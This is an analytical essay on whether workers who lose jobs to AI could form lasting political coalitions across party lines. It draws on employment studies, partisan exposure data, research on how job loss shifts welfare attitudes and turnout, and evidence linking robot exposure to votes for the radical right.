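# AI Job Loss and Political Stability: Could Displaced Workers Form Lasting Coalitions Across Ideological Lines?

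## The question, its terms and the state of AI job loss

AI job loss is the disappearance of paid work, or of openings for new workers, because a computer program or robot now does the tasks. It follows many earlier technological shocks, some of which remade politics. According to the essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political adjustment to the Industrial Revolution took most of a century and included Chartism (the British campaign for working men's votes), the rise of socialist parties, the labour movement and a series of revolutions and near-revolutions.

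Nobody knows yet whether AI will do anything similar. If it does, voters on the left and right who agree on little else could lose the same kind of job to the same few companies. Could they then act together, and for how long? A broad alliance might win policies, such as income support or limits on automation, that neither side could win alone. If displaced workers split along party lines instead, their grievances would probably worsen the existing conflict.

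### Terms

A *displaced worker* is someone who has lost a job, or cannot enter an occupation, because a machine or program now does the work. The term covers a translator whose agency has switched to software. It also covers a language graduate whom the agency would have hired five years ago, even though layoff counts do not include her.

*Exposure* means the extent to which AI or robots could do an occupation's tasks, which differs from job loss. A highly exposed bookkeeper can still have a secure job if her firm has not bought AI software or if the software makes her more useful.

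A *cross-ideological coalition* is an alliance of people or groups with different general political outlooks who act together towards a shared demand. A socialist union branch and a conservative church that campaign for severance pay at the same warehouse would form one. A *lasting coalition* is one that survives a national election and a quarrel over an issue outside its founding demand. The union and the church would qualify if they were still campaigning together after backing rival presidential candidates and after a public row over abortion. The standard is this strict because politicians have little to fear from an alliance that dissolves at the first election.

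*Populism* is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Both left-wing and right-wing programmes can be populist, which makes populism look like a natural way to unite the two sides. But two movements that denounce "the elite" can mean different people, such as billionaires in one case and civil servants and professors in the other.

*Political stability* means that a society keeps settling its conflicts through accepted institutions, without large-scale violence or breakdown. Governments and policies can still change. The Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections of November 2026 was an ordinary change of this kind, whereas refusing to seat the winners would have been instability.

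### Four things that look like a coalition

Agreement between left and right can mean at least four different things, but many commentators on AI and politics treat any sign of it as the beginning of an alliance.

The weakest is a similarity in poll answers. In February 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that nearly two-thirds of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Garekar, 2026, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*). Their answers committed them to nothing, and they may have had opposite regulations in mind. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* notes that broad questions about regulating AI draw support from both parties, but more specific ones show a partisan gap, with Democrats more supportive of economic intervention. People can also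 hold an opinion without caring much about it. When a Fox News poll in April 2026 asked Americans to name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1% named AI.

A second case is leaders who take a public position together. A left-wing senator and a right-wing broadcaster can quickly sign the same letter against an AI company, but their followers may never hear of it, or may excuse it as an unusual tactic.

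A majority can also form on a single ballot measure. People who disagree about everything else can vote together to keep a data centre (a warehouse of computers that run AI) out of their county, and many of them will vote for opposing candidates on the same ballot.

A voting bloc is a group whose members choose candidates based on a shared interest, such as pensioners who would desert any party that cut their pensions. A bloc is the hardest of the four to build, but it is the only one that gives politicians a continuing reason to keep a promise. Reacting to the Annenberg survey, the political scientist Matt Levendusky said there were "real potential rewards to either party" that could convince the public on AI. He may well be right, but if one party won those rewards, a concern now shared across parties would become partisan.

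### The argument in six premises

The case for a lasting coalition of displaced workers is easier to judge in pieces. It needs all of the following to be true:

1. The risk of job loss crosses party lines. If AI mostly threatened one party's voters, the other party's voters would have no loss of their own to bring to the alliance.
2. Job loss moves people's politics in a common direction and leaves them politically active. Workers who react by moving to opposite extremes cannot combine, and workers who stop voting have little to combine with.
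3. The shared loss outweighs the identities that divide them, such as party, race, religion and region.
4. They agree on a culprit and a remedy. Two people may both be angry about a lost job when one blames the AI company and the other blames immigration. They may also agree on the company and then part ways over whether to tax it, ban its product or break it up.
5. They can organise and have leverage, meaning some way to impose a cost on those who ignore them. Strikers can stop production. People without jobs have no work to withhold.
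6. The alliance survives success, defeat and quarrels. A victory can remove the reason for staying together, and a defeat can set the partners to blaming each other.

Because the argument needs all six premises to hold, moderate doubts about each add up fast. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance that all six held would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. This is not an estimate, because the real premises are not independent. A shock large enough to reach every kind of voter would also make the loss harder to ignore, and perhaps the culprit easier to name, which raises the chance that all six hold. The calculation does show why even strong evidence for one premise settles little about the whole argument.

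Some kinds of agreement require less than a lasting coalition does. People can give similar answers in a poll if they agree only vaguely about who is to blame and what should be done. A ballot measure requires enough organisation to get it on the ballot and one remedy that people will accept on the day of the vote. People can do both while staying just as loyal to their party or church. So even if the full argument for lasting coalitions fails, there would still be room for a good deal of cross-party politics about AI, some of it effective.

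### How far job loss has gone

All six premises concern people who have lost work to AI, so it matters how many there are. As of December 2026, general statistics show no mass displacement. The American unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November, according to official figures reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). But the economy lost 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000, and unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. The share of adults in work or looking for it fell to 61.8%, according to *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (Xinhua, 2026). Economists interpreted the report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", since most people who want work have it. Dean Baker of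 the Center for Economic and Policy Research warned against judging from one month alone and pointed out that, with net immigration near zero, even slow job growth can hold unemployment steady.

The best evidence of displacement concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could take on. They found no economy-wide job loss. Even in the most exposed fifth, total employment had grown by about 4% since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, compared with about 6% in the whole sample.

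Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% over the period, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. The study's headline figure of 19% is the gap between the exposed jobs' current level, 89% of what it was, and the 110% they would have reached had they kept pace with the rest. Roughly half of that gap reflects growth in the less exposed occupations. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, with dismissals and resignations playing a smaller part. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

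Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these facts but do not claim to have isolated the effect of AI. The gap narrows when they control for education, and some of it emerged before ChatGPT. It is also larger in their payroll sample, which leans towards big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (January 2026) judged the AI diagnosis flawed, in response to an earlier version of the paper that put the relative decline at 16%. The gap has kept widening since, long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the rival explanation that higher rates caused it. AI probably contributes to the gap, but the size of its effect is unknown.

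French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, compared young people's permanent contracts in more and less exposed occupations. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026), which put the shortfall in exposed occupations at about 75,000 hires a year. Departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Young people who already had jobs in exposed occupations were staying in them, so those looking for such jobs found fewer vacancies. Firms that reported heavy use of AI employed about as many people as other firms did.

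The Canadian evidence is mixed. In November, CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported that a Statistics Canada study had found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations. Hiring of workers aged 15 to 29 did weaken, but the hiring rate fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI, from 4% to 3.3%, than in jobs more open to substitution, where it fell from 3.2% to 3%. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, listed tariffs, immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic as other possible causes. The Bank of Canada, however, found that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019, and attributed the rise to difficulty in finding work rather than to more frequent layoffs or resignations.

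Where AI affects employment, it seems to do so mostly through jobs that employers never fill. This matters for politics because a graduate whose applications go unanswered cannot tell whether a program, a tariff or a stronger candidate is responsible, whereas a factory closure produces a list of names, a date and a company to blame. Announcements of AI job cuts are also a poor guide to AI's effect. Garekar cites a count of more than 115,000 jobs lost to AI in the first months of 2026, less than a tenth of one per cent of the American labour force, and the French Treasury observed in June that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

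### Forecasts of unemployment

The alarming numbers about AI job loss are forecasts. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* starts from this forecast. Anthropic has since published three economic scenarios. In the most extreme, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030 while the economy grows by 15% a year, according to In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* (2026). The left-wing magazine pointed out that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its pitch to investors rested on AI's ability to do a growing share of human work. Because a forecast of mass job loss is an advertisement to shareholders as well as a warning to voters, the number should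 be treated with care, though it isn't necessarily wrong.

Economists expect much less. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, practised forecasters and members of the public. The economists foresaw unemployment of around 5%, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. Even if progress were "rapid", with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks, they forecast only 6% in both 2030 and 2050. They disagreed more about the economic effects of capable AI than about how capable AI would become.

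The two camps are closer than their unemployment figures of 6% and 20% make them appear, because the unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work. Under rapid progress, the economists' forecasts for labour force participation in 2050 ranged from roughly 45% to 65%. If participation stayed at its present 61.8%, unemployment of 20% would leave about 49% of adults in work, whereas participation of 45% with unemployment of only 6% would leave about 42%. The more pessimistic economists therefore allow for a larger loss of work than Amodei does, though over 25 years instead of five, and partly because the population is ageing.

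Political trouble might also begin well short of 20%. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a real populist backlash once unemployment rises by two percentage points and people have a clear story for blaming AI. The essay concedes that this threshold is arbitrary, but bases it on estimates that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. At that rate, the effect of a two-point rise would have been enough to reverse the 2024 American election. The same rise from November's 4.0% would bring unemployment to 6%, the figure that economists gave for rapid progress.

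No country has yet had a large population of workers who lost their jobs to AI, so nobody has observed how such people vote or whom they join. Much of the evidence on the six premises therefore comes from earlier shocks: industrial robots, competition from Chinese imports, the Depression and the first factories. None of them is a close match. Factory closures were concentrated in particular towns, whereas job losses from AI have so far been scattered. In the Depression, the rich lost money while workers lost jobs, but in the future that the AI companies describe, unemployment would rise during a boom.

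## Whether the risk of losing work crosses party lines

Voters on the left and right can form a coalition over job loss only if both groups are at risk of losing work. Political scientists have studied the similar question of when people with good incomes support payments to the unemployed. Their research gives some reason to think that AI could create unusually broad support for such payments across income levels, but those supporters could still belong mostly to one party.

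### Risk, income and support for social insurance

Rehm, Hacker and Schlesinger (2012), in *Insecure Alliances*, start from two reasons for supporting the welfare state. People on low incomes tend to receive more than they pay in, and people in insecure jobs benefit from the insurance, even if they currently earn a lot. The breadth of support then depends on how much these groups overlap. If the poor also bear most of the risk, everyone else has little reason to pay for benefits, but if many insecure people earn good money, benefits have supporters at every income level and opinion is less polarised.

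In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 30 are poor and 30 have a high risk of losing their jobs. If everyone who is poor or at risk supports unemployment benefits and nobody else does, the number of supporters is 60 minus the number of people who are both poor and at risk, who would otherwise be counted twice.

| Who bears the risk | Both poor and at risk | Supporters out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the poor | 30 | 30 |
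| Rich and poor alike | 9 | 51 |
| Only people who are not poor | 0 | 60 |

The 9 in the middle row is 30% of the 30 poor people, the number expected by chance. Poverty and risk are equally common in all three rows, but support for benefits doubles from the top row to the bottom. Benefits win a majority when fewer than 10 people are both poor and at risk.

Rehm and colleagues tested the idea in 13 rich democracies, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden. For each country they calculated the correlation between people's incomes and the risk of unemployment in their occupations. A correlation of −1 would mean that risk falls exactly in step with income, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship. The figures ran from roughly −0.35 to −0.15, so poorer people tended to face more risk in every country, but the link was much stronger in some than in others. They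 then compared these figures with answers to a survey question on whether the government should provide a decent standard of living for the unemployed. Support was broader where risk and low income overlapped less. In their supplementary results, moving from the strongest correlation to the weakest goes with a drop of about ten percentage points in the share of people who thought this "definitely should not be" the government's responsibility.

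Thirteen countries make a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. The pattern held, however, after the researchers controlled for the unemployment rate and then also for income inequality, social spending or the type of unemployment system. They found it within the United States too, when they used a new survey to compare areas of social policy. Americans supported government action more widely in policy areas where the insecure and the poor overlapped less. The result was weaker for spending on existing federal programmes. Average support followed the pattern, but the share of firm opponents barely changed.

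### When AI moves risk up the income scale

Earlier automation mostly replaced routine and manual work, which added to the risks of people who already earned little. AI seems to threaten better-paid work more. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, a March 2026 report from the Digital Planet research group at Tufts University, projects that over the next two to five years job losses will reach 57% for writers and authors and 55% for computer programmers. By industry, the projected losses are 18% in information, 2.9% in construction and 0.6% in hotels and restaurants. The report's totals imply that the average vulnerable job pays about $81,000 a year, compared with about $66,000 for all the jobs it covers. The 38% of workers it calls "AI-proof" are in the country's lowest-paid jobs.

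The pattern varies by industry. In manufacturing, the vulnerable jobs tend to be better-paid office jobs, while in finance and insurance they are more often clerical jobs near the bottom of the pay scale. Clerical workers may also find it harder to recover from losing a job. AI therefore threatens many lower-paid workers as well as programmers.

In the example of 100 people, suppose that only the 30 poor people are at risk at first, and that AI then puts 25 of the 70 better-off people at high risk without making anyone else safer. Support for benefits would rise from 30 people to 55, a majority. If AI has this effect, Rehm and colleagues' model predicts broader support for social insurance than earlier automation produced.

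But their model sorts people by income and risk, not by party. Suppose that the 100 people include 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, with 15 poor people in each party. If 20 of the 25 newly insecure people are Democrats, support for benefits rises from 30% to 70% among Democrats but only from 30% to 40% among Republicans. Overall support reaches 55%, a majority, but a 30-point gap opens between the parties. Whether AI unites or divides the parties therefore depends on how the new risk is distributed between them.

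### How exposure divides by party and place

*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) has the best data on individuals, from a Gallup panel of more than 17,000 American workers aged 25 to 65, surveyed in 2024 and 2025. It gives each worker's occupation an exposure score, which is roughly the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time, counting tasks that would also need extra software as half. In the last quarter of 2025, the average score was 0.459 for Democrats and 0.433 for Republicans.

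The difference is small, about 0.18 standard deviations over the whole period. If the exposure scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Democrat would have a more exposed job than a randomly chosen Republican about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Differences in education and industry account for most of the gap. In the sample, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans. When Bloom and Makridis compared people with similar education in the same industry, the party gap in exposure nearly disappeared.

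Age had no clear relationship with exposure in this sample, but the sample leaves out most of the 22-to-25 age group, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an employment gap. Bloom and Makridis assigned independents to the last party they had named and dropped those who had never named one, so the figures exclude some of the voters a new coalition might find easiest to recruit.

Fear of losing a job was almost as evenly spread as exposure. About 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it at least somewhat likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. Given the size of the two groups, Republicans made up about two in five of the worried workers. But in a revised version of the paper, Bloom and Makridis report that a gap of 4.2 percentage points between the parties had appeared by the first quarter of 2026. People's education and occupations cannot have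 changed much in a few months. They suggest that beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than circumstances. That would make a coalition harder to form, since people doing the same work might disagree along party lines about whether their jobs are at risk.

The county data look more partisan than the survey. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, a Brookings Institution report, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) combined each county's mix of occupations with data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. They gave twice as much weight to uses in which Claude does most of the task as to uses in which it works with a person. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and those 62 held three-quarters of the 100 counties' population. The Democratic lean is stronger than 62 to 38 suggests, because Donald Trump carried the great majority of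 American counties that year.

A county's vote, however, doesn't show how the people in its exposed jobs vote. Manhattan, for example, has both Republican bankers and Democratic cooks. Muro and colleagues stress that the pattern reflects where people with certain skills live, and that AI exposure did not make these places Democratic. Exposure also differs only modestly between states. It is 13% to 17% in places such as Massachusetts, New York and California, and 10% to 11% in Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. Some Republican states could lose many jobs in absolute terms. Digital Planet lists Texas and Florida among the five states that account for four in ten of its projected job losses.

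The evidence supports a modest form of the first premise, that the risk of losing work crosses party lines. Enough Republicans have jobs exposed to AI to supply half of a coalition, but a Republican politician can find many districts where few voters hold such jobs.

### Leicht's argument that AI will divide the parties

In *AI & Jobs*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects the risk of losing work to AI to set Democrats and Republicans against each other. He wrote soon after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in 2025. He argues that city dwellers are at greater risk because white-collar work is more exposed than manual work, and that the young are at greater risk because junior jobs are more exposed than senior ones. Both groups lean Democratic, so he expects Democratic politicians to hear from anxious constituents who want action, while Republicans can treat the losses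 as "other people's jobs". He suggests that some Republican voters may even enjoy watching coastal professionals lose their jobs.

Leicht adds some reasons unrelated to who is exposed. A governing party gains little by campaigning against a development it has presided over, and the Trump administration has publicly embraced AI companies and their building projects. Republicans would also lose donors and their alliance with the part of the technology industry that backs them if they turned against AI. Democrats who already campaign against large corporations could easily campaign against AI too.

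Leicht also thinks Republicans could present AI as a trade in which the country loses office work and gains blue-collar jobs building data centres. This argument would fit their case for tariffs, which also rests on the special value of manual and industrial jobs. He doubts the policy would work, but a few visible construction jobs would be enough to make the argument useful in a campaign. If it succeeded, electricians would see data centres as a source of work, while laid-off copywriters would see them as a threat.

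Leicht himself is unsure how much the exposure figures matter, because anxiety about job loss usually drives politics more than the loss itself, and anxiety may not follow the figures closely. The Gallup data support his doubt, since a party gap of 0.026 on the exposure score is too small to split the electorate without help from politicians. His argument about incumbency is stronger, but it holds only until the presidency changes parties, because a Democratic president who presided over mass layoffs would find it just as hard to campaign against them. If robots learn to do much more manual work, the difference in exposure between office and manual workers will start to shrink.

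Neither party had a clear advantage on AI in the spring of 2026. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) cites a March NBC News poll in which 20% of Americans thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% thought Democrats would. Bove points out that a concentration of worried voters in Democratic areas could also hurt Democrats, because they have the most supporters to disappoint.

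### The "Wired Belt"

By contrast, Bhaskar Chakravorti, who led the Digital Planet research, thinks that much the same workers could, with proper organisation, become a stronger political force than any the United States has seen in recent decades. They write well, they understand data, and "they know their congressman's phone number". He calls the places where they live the "Wired Belt", after the Rust Belt of closed factories. Angelo (2026), in *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt*, says it includes the suburbs around Philadelphia, Atlanta, Phoenix and Detroit, in states that either party can win. Many of these workers lean Democratic, but they shifted right in 2024, so both parties have a reason to compete for them.

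Small shifts in such places can decide elections. Trump won Wisconsin by about 29,000 votes in 2024, and Chakravorti mentions swings of 100,000 votes across the contested states. He estimates that one-sixth of the 9.3 million vulnerable jobs, or about 1.5 million, are in swing states. If one in twenty of those workers switched parties, that would shift 75,000 votes.

The Wired Belt matters because of where its votes count, but that doesn't mean swing states will lose an unusually large share of their jobs to AI. The seven states that the campaigns contested most closely in 2024 have about 18% of the American population, so a sixth of the vulnerable jobs is no more than their share. Muro and colleagues also found that exposure varies among these states, with Arizona and Georgia among the 15 most exposed in the country, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in the middle, and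 Nevada last.

On Chakravorti's argument, suburban professionals have influence, but they could use it without forming an alliance across ideological lines. If 75,000 laid-off suburban analysts all switched from one party to the other, they could decide a presidential election without ever working with a socialist or a Christian conservative. Politicians might also design help around them, with retraining grants for graduates and little for warehouse workers. By the index's figures, knowledge-heavy cities face 3.5 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing regions. People in the old Rust Belt might fairly ask why Washington paid attention to job loss only when it reached the suburbs.

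The case for the Wired Belt is still a good answer to one part of Leicht's argument. Republicans can dismiss job losses in Manhattan with little political risk, but they would find it harder to dismiss losses in Bucks County, outside Philadelphia, where they need the votes. A party that needs some of the voters at risk of losing work may offer them something even if most such voters support its opponents.

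### Exposed work and lost work

Both arguments assume that exposed workers will lose their jobs, or at least fear that they will. But exposure need not lead to job loss, and studies so far have found mixed effects. Bloom and Makridis cite both falling employment among young Americans in exposed occupations and a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found effects close to zero on earnings and hours over the first two years of chatbot use. Johnston and Makridis found modest gains in American employment and wages up to 2024. Digital Planet estimates how much exposure will turn into job loss. Its central estimate is 9.3 million jobs, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million depending on how fast firms adopt AI, and it deliberately excludes any jobs that AI creates. The index is more useful for comparing places than for predicting total job losses.

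Hiring for AI skills may already have affected the 2024 election. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (2025), Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues studied how American counties' votes changed between 2020 and 2024. They measured AI adoption by the number of job vacancies for people with AI skills per unemployed person. To separate its effect from other local trends, they combined each county's mix of occupations with the national surge in demand for AI skills after ChatGPT's release. Where AI hiring was one standard deviation higher, the Democratic vote share rose by 3.4 percentage points. The increase was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

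Antoniades and colleagues give two explanations: moderate voters saw the local economy improve and rewarded the president's party, then the Democrats, and the new jobs drew in educated workers who already leaned left. A single election under a Democratic president cannot show whether voters rewarded the left or the party in power. The effect is also surprisingly large for a change of about 0.1% in the share of vacancies. The measure may be picking up other advantages of places that attract technology firms, although the result held after controlling for robots, import competition and the pandemic.

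Even with those doubts, the study makes maps of exposure harder to interpret, because a county with many exposed jobs may also have many people whom AI has made better off. In Seattle, an engineer who builds AI systems and a technical writer who loses work to those systems may live on the same street and vote for the same party, but only the writer has a reason to join a coalition of the displaced.

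### Losses among people like oneself

A coalition might still draw on many people besides those who lose their jobs. Most voters have only a rough idea of the national economy, and Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg (2014) argue in *Mecro-Economic Voting* that voters fill the gap with what they know about people similar to themselves. If many people like you are out of work, you will tend to think unemployment is high everywhere.

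Good Authority's *Sociotropic voting and the media* (2010) describes a 2006 survey that asked Americans to estimate unemployment and petrol prices in their home states, instead of asking only whether the economy was good or bad. People's estimates of unemployment responded to the economic conditions of people similar to themselves and were correlated with how they voted. Over time, state unemployment also moved with people's views of the national economy and their support for the president. Some of the link between estimates and votes may run the other way, because people who like the president tend to describe the economy more favourably.

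The effect could make AI job loss matter politically well before it noticeably raises national unemployment. An accountant who keeps her job may change her vote after three colleagues lose theirs. If AI displaced 2% of workers, and each had five peers who noticed and had no other displaced friend, another 10% of workers would have seen job loss among their peers.

Yet peers tend to resemble each other in politics as well as in work. If the displaced are mostly graduates in large cities, the people who notice will mostly be graduates in large cities too. A welder in Wyoming who judges the economy by how his friends are doing may conclude that it is fine, because they are also welders. When people react to their peers' job losses, more voters become concerned, but each party's voters can also end up with a different picture of the economy. Parents may be an exception. A Republican electrician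 whose daughter cannot find work with her accounting degree hears about the problem from her, whatever his party says.

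## What losing a job does to a person's politics

A shared job loss helps a coalition only if it changes people's politics in similar ways and leaves them willing to act, as the second premise assumes. The research covers people who fear losing their jobs, people who have recently lost them, and people who have been out of work for a year or more. These groups behave differently, so findings about one group can't be assumed to apply to the others.

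### The months after a layoff

Margalit (2013), in *Explaining Social Policy Preferences*, followed the same national sample of Americans through four surveys between July 2007 and March 2011, a period that included the Great Recession. This made it possible to compare people's answers before and after they lost work. A single survey could not show whether a layoff changed anyone's mind, because people who favour welfare may also tend to have insecure jobs.

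Margalit (2013), writing for a London School of Economics blog, reported that losing a job raised the probability of supporting more welfare spending by 22 to 25 percentage points, other things being equal. A fall in household income had a much smaller effect. Laid-off people's views on global warming and cultural values did not shift in the same way, which suggests that they were reacting to the layoff rather than moving left in general. It also suggests that conservatives and progressives who now agreed about benefits still disagreed about much else.

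The change was far larger among Republicans and independents than among Democrats. Many Democrats already supported welfare, so their support could not rise much, but Margalit found that this did not explain the whole difference. Margalit speculates that Democrats who opposed welfare before the recession held unusually firm views, since they had already broken with their party on the issue.

Democrats and Republicans who lost their jobs ended up closer together on welfare, which strongly supports the first half of the premise. But in the rest of the public, support for helping the needy and the unemployed fell among Democrats, independents and especially Republicans, perhaps because people worried about the budget deficit. Laid-off Republicans therefore moved towards Democrats and away from other Republicans. An organiser might see them as potential recruits, but a Republican politician would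 see them as a small minority at odds with the party's other voters.

The change was also short-lived. As people found work again, their support for welfare spending dropped, more often among those on the right. A cross-party campaign would therefore be most likely to lose the conservatives it most needed. If the campaign took two years to reach a vote, many of its early supporters would have new jobs by then, and the organisers would have to replace them with people who had lost work more recently.

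Losing a job to AI might change people's politics for longer. Margalit found that support faded as people's employment situations improved, but a translator who ends up in a warehouse on half her former pay might not feel that her situation has improved. The clearest signs of displacement by AI so far are also among young people whom firms never hired, and the study cannot show how they will react because it concerns people who lost jobs.

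Research elsewhere mostly agrees, though who reacts varies. Margalit cites a Swedish panel study by Linna Marten, in which job loss raised support for social insurance, but people who had found new work resembled those who had never lost a job. In Germany, *COVID-19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State* (2024) found that losing a job during the pandemic significantly raised support for protecting the unemployed. Sachweh compared three countries after the Great Recession and found that demand for more welfare was associated with losing one's own job in Britain and with acquaintances losing theirs in Sweden, with no clear pattern in Germany.

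### Long unemployment and withdrawal from politics

People who are out of work for a long time have more reason to keep demanding help, but they may stop taking part in politics. The classic account is *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933), a study of an Austrian village near Vienna whose textile factory closed in 1929 and 1930, leaving most families without a wage. The researchers collected club records, household budgets and diaries, and timed how fast people walked down the main street.

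*Marienthal: The Sociography of an Unemployed Community* described the village as a "weary community". Villagers had more free time but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' serious daily newspaper fell by 60%, while those to the party's lighter paper fell by only 27%. Political organisations lost members. Villagers also sent the authorities more anonymous reports accusing neighbours of working while drawing relief, and most of the accusations proved unfounded.

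Political activity in Marienthal declined even though the village had much of what an organiser of displaced workers would want. People had lost their jobs at the same factory at about the same time, they knew one another, and the village already had a strong workers' party. Office workers laid off today are scattered across suburbs and would start with fewer of these advantages, but most would also be much less poor than the villagers, some of whom had exhausted their relief. The researchers had no similar village with a working factory for comparison, so they could not separate the effect of unemployment from everything else happening in Austria in those years.

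*Injury to Insult* (Schlozman and Verba, 1979), which drew on a 1976 survey of workers in American cities, reached a different diagnosis. It treated political action as the last step in a sequence, in which people feel a hardship, come to see it as the government's business, form a demand and then act on it. The unemployed felt the hardship and wanted the government to do more about jobs. But they were not much more radical or class-conscious than people in work, and most still believed in individual opportunity. They also took less part in politics, mainly because they tended to have less education and other existing disadvantages that go with low participation even among people with jobs. If AI displaces graduates, who vote and write to politicians more than most people, they might stay politically active after losing their jobs.

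More recent research suggests that unemployment itself makes people somewhat less likely to vote. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science at Oxford describes a study by Leo Azzollini, covering 26 European countries, in which people who had been unemployed were 9% less likely to vote than people who never had been. The difference persisted even among those who had since found work, and people who had felt stigmatised by unemployment were especially likely to withdraw. This gives some reason to expect less withdrawal after mass layoffs, because someone who loses a job along with half the office has less cause for shame than someone dismissed alone. Young people whose job applications are rejected one by one may be more likely to withdraw. *Doubly disadvantaged* (2023), which draws on British household surveys from 1991 to 2020, starts from the hypothesis that unemployment reduces voting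 more when it comes early in life.

However, Azzollini also found slightly higher turnout in regions with higher unemployment. In *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer*, Burden and Wichowsky (2014) found that higher unemployment in American states and counties raised turnout. These results are compatible with unemployed people voting less, since most voters in a depressed area still have jobs and may turn out because they are worried or angry about the local economy.

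People who stop voting after losing a job may still act politically in other ways. *Personal crises reduce voter turnout* (Dolan, 2025) describes American research that linked job loss, eviction and financial distress to lower turnout. The research also found that these crises pushed some people into other kinds of political action, especially when the crisis was already a political issue, as it was during the pandemic. In Brazil, workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs became more likely to join a party and to run for local office. A movement needs only a few such people as leaders, but many more people have to vote for them.

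An example with invented starting figures shows how much lower turnout might matter. Suppose that out of 100 workers, 75 usually vote and 40 want more welfare spending. If the two are unrelated, 30 people do both. All 100 then lose their jobs. If another 23 come to support more spending, as Margalit's estimate implies, and turnout falls by 9%, to about 68, as in Azzollini's study, the number who both want more spending and vote still rises to about 43. Once the workers have jobs again, however, the added support for spending fades while turnout stays low, and the number falls to about 27, fewer than before the layoffs. The two effects were measured on different continents, but if both apply to the same people, supporters of welfare would have only a short time to use their new votes.

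### Robots and the radical right

People who support welfare do not always vote for the parties that offer it. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that people more vulnerable to automation by industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. Radical-right parties combine populism and authoritarian values with nativism, the view that a country should put its native-born people first.

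A person's current job is a poor guide to whether they are vulnerable to automation. In *We Were the Robots* (2019), an early version of their research, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig gave the example of a factory worker who loses a well-paid job to a robot and becomes a janitor in a fast-food restaurant. Robots are bad at cleaning restaurants, so a measure based on current jobs would count the janitor as safe. It would also leave out people who are still unemployed and young people who would once have gone to work in the factory.

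Their solution was to estimate what job each person would probably have had before the robots arrived. They combined three things:

1. The probability that someone of that age, gender and education, in that region, would have worked in each occupation, based on employment records from the early 1990s.
2. A score for how easily machines could take over each occupation.
3. The pace at which the person's country was installing robots.

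They multiplied each probability by the score for that occupation and added the results to get a person's vulnerability, then multiplied that by the pace of robot adoption to get the person's exposure. Suppose there are only two occupations, assembly work with a score of 0.9 and care work with a score of 0.1. A man with an even chance of either has a vulnerability of 0.5. A woman with a 10% chance of assembly work has a vulnerability of 0.18. If the country's stock of robots grew by 20% in the period before an election, his exposure is 0.10 and hers is 0.036, whatever jobs they hold now.

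According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked, someone at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than someone at the 25th percentile. This is a large relative difference, because average support in the sample was only around 5%. If support were 3.5% among the less exposed, for example, it would be 7% among the more exposed, though 93% of the more exposed would still have voted for someone else. The gap was wider where exposure was more unequal, reaching 6.5 points between the most and least exposed people in the Nord region of France in 2002.

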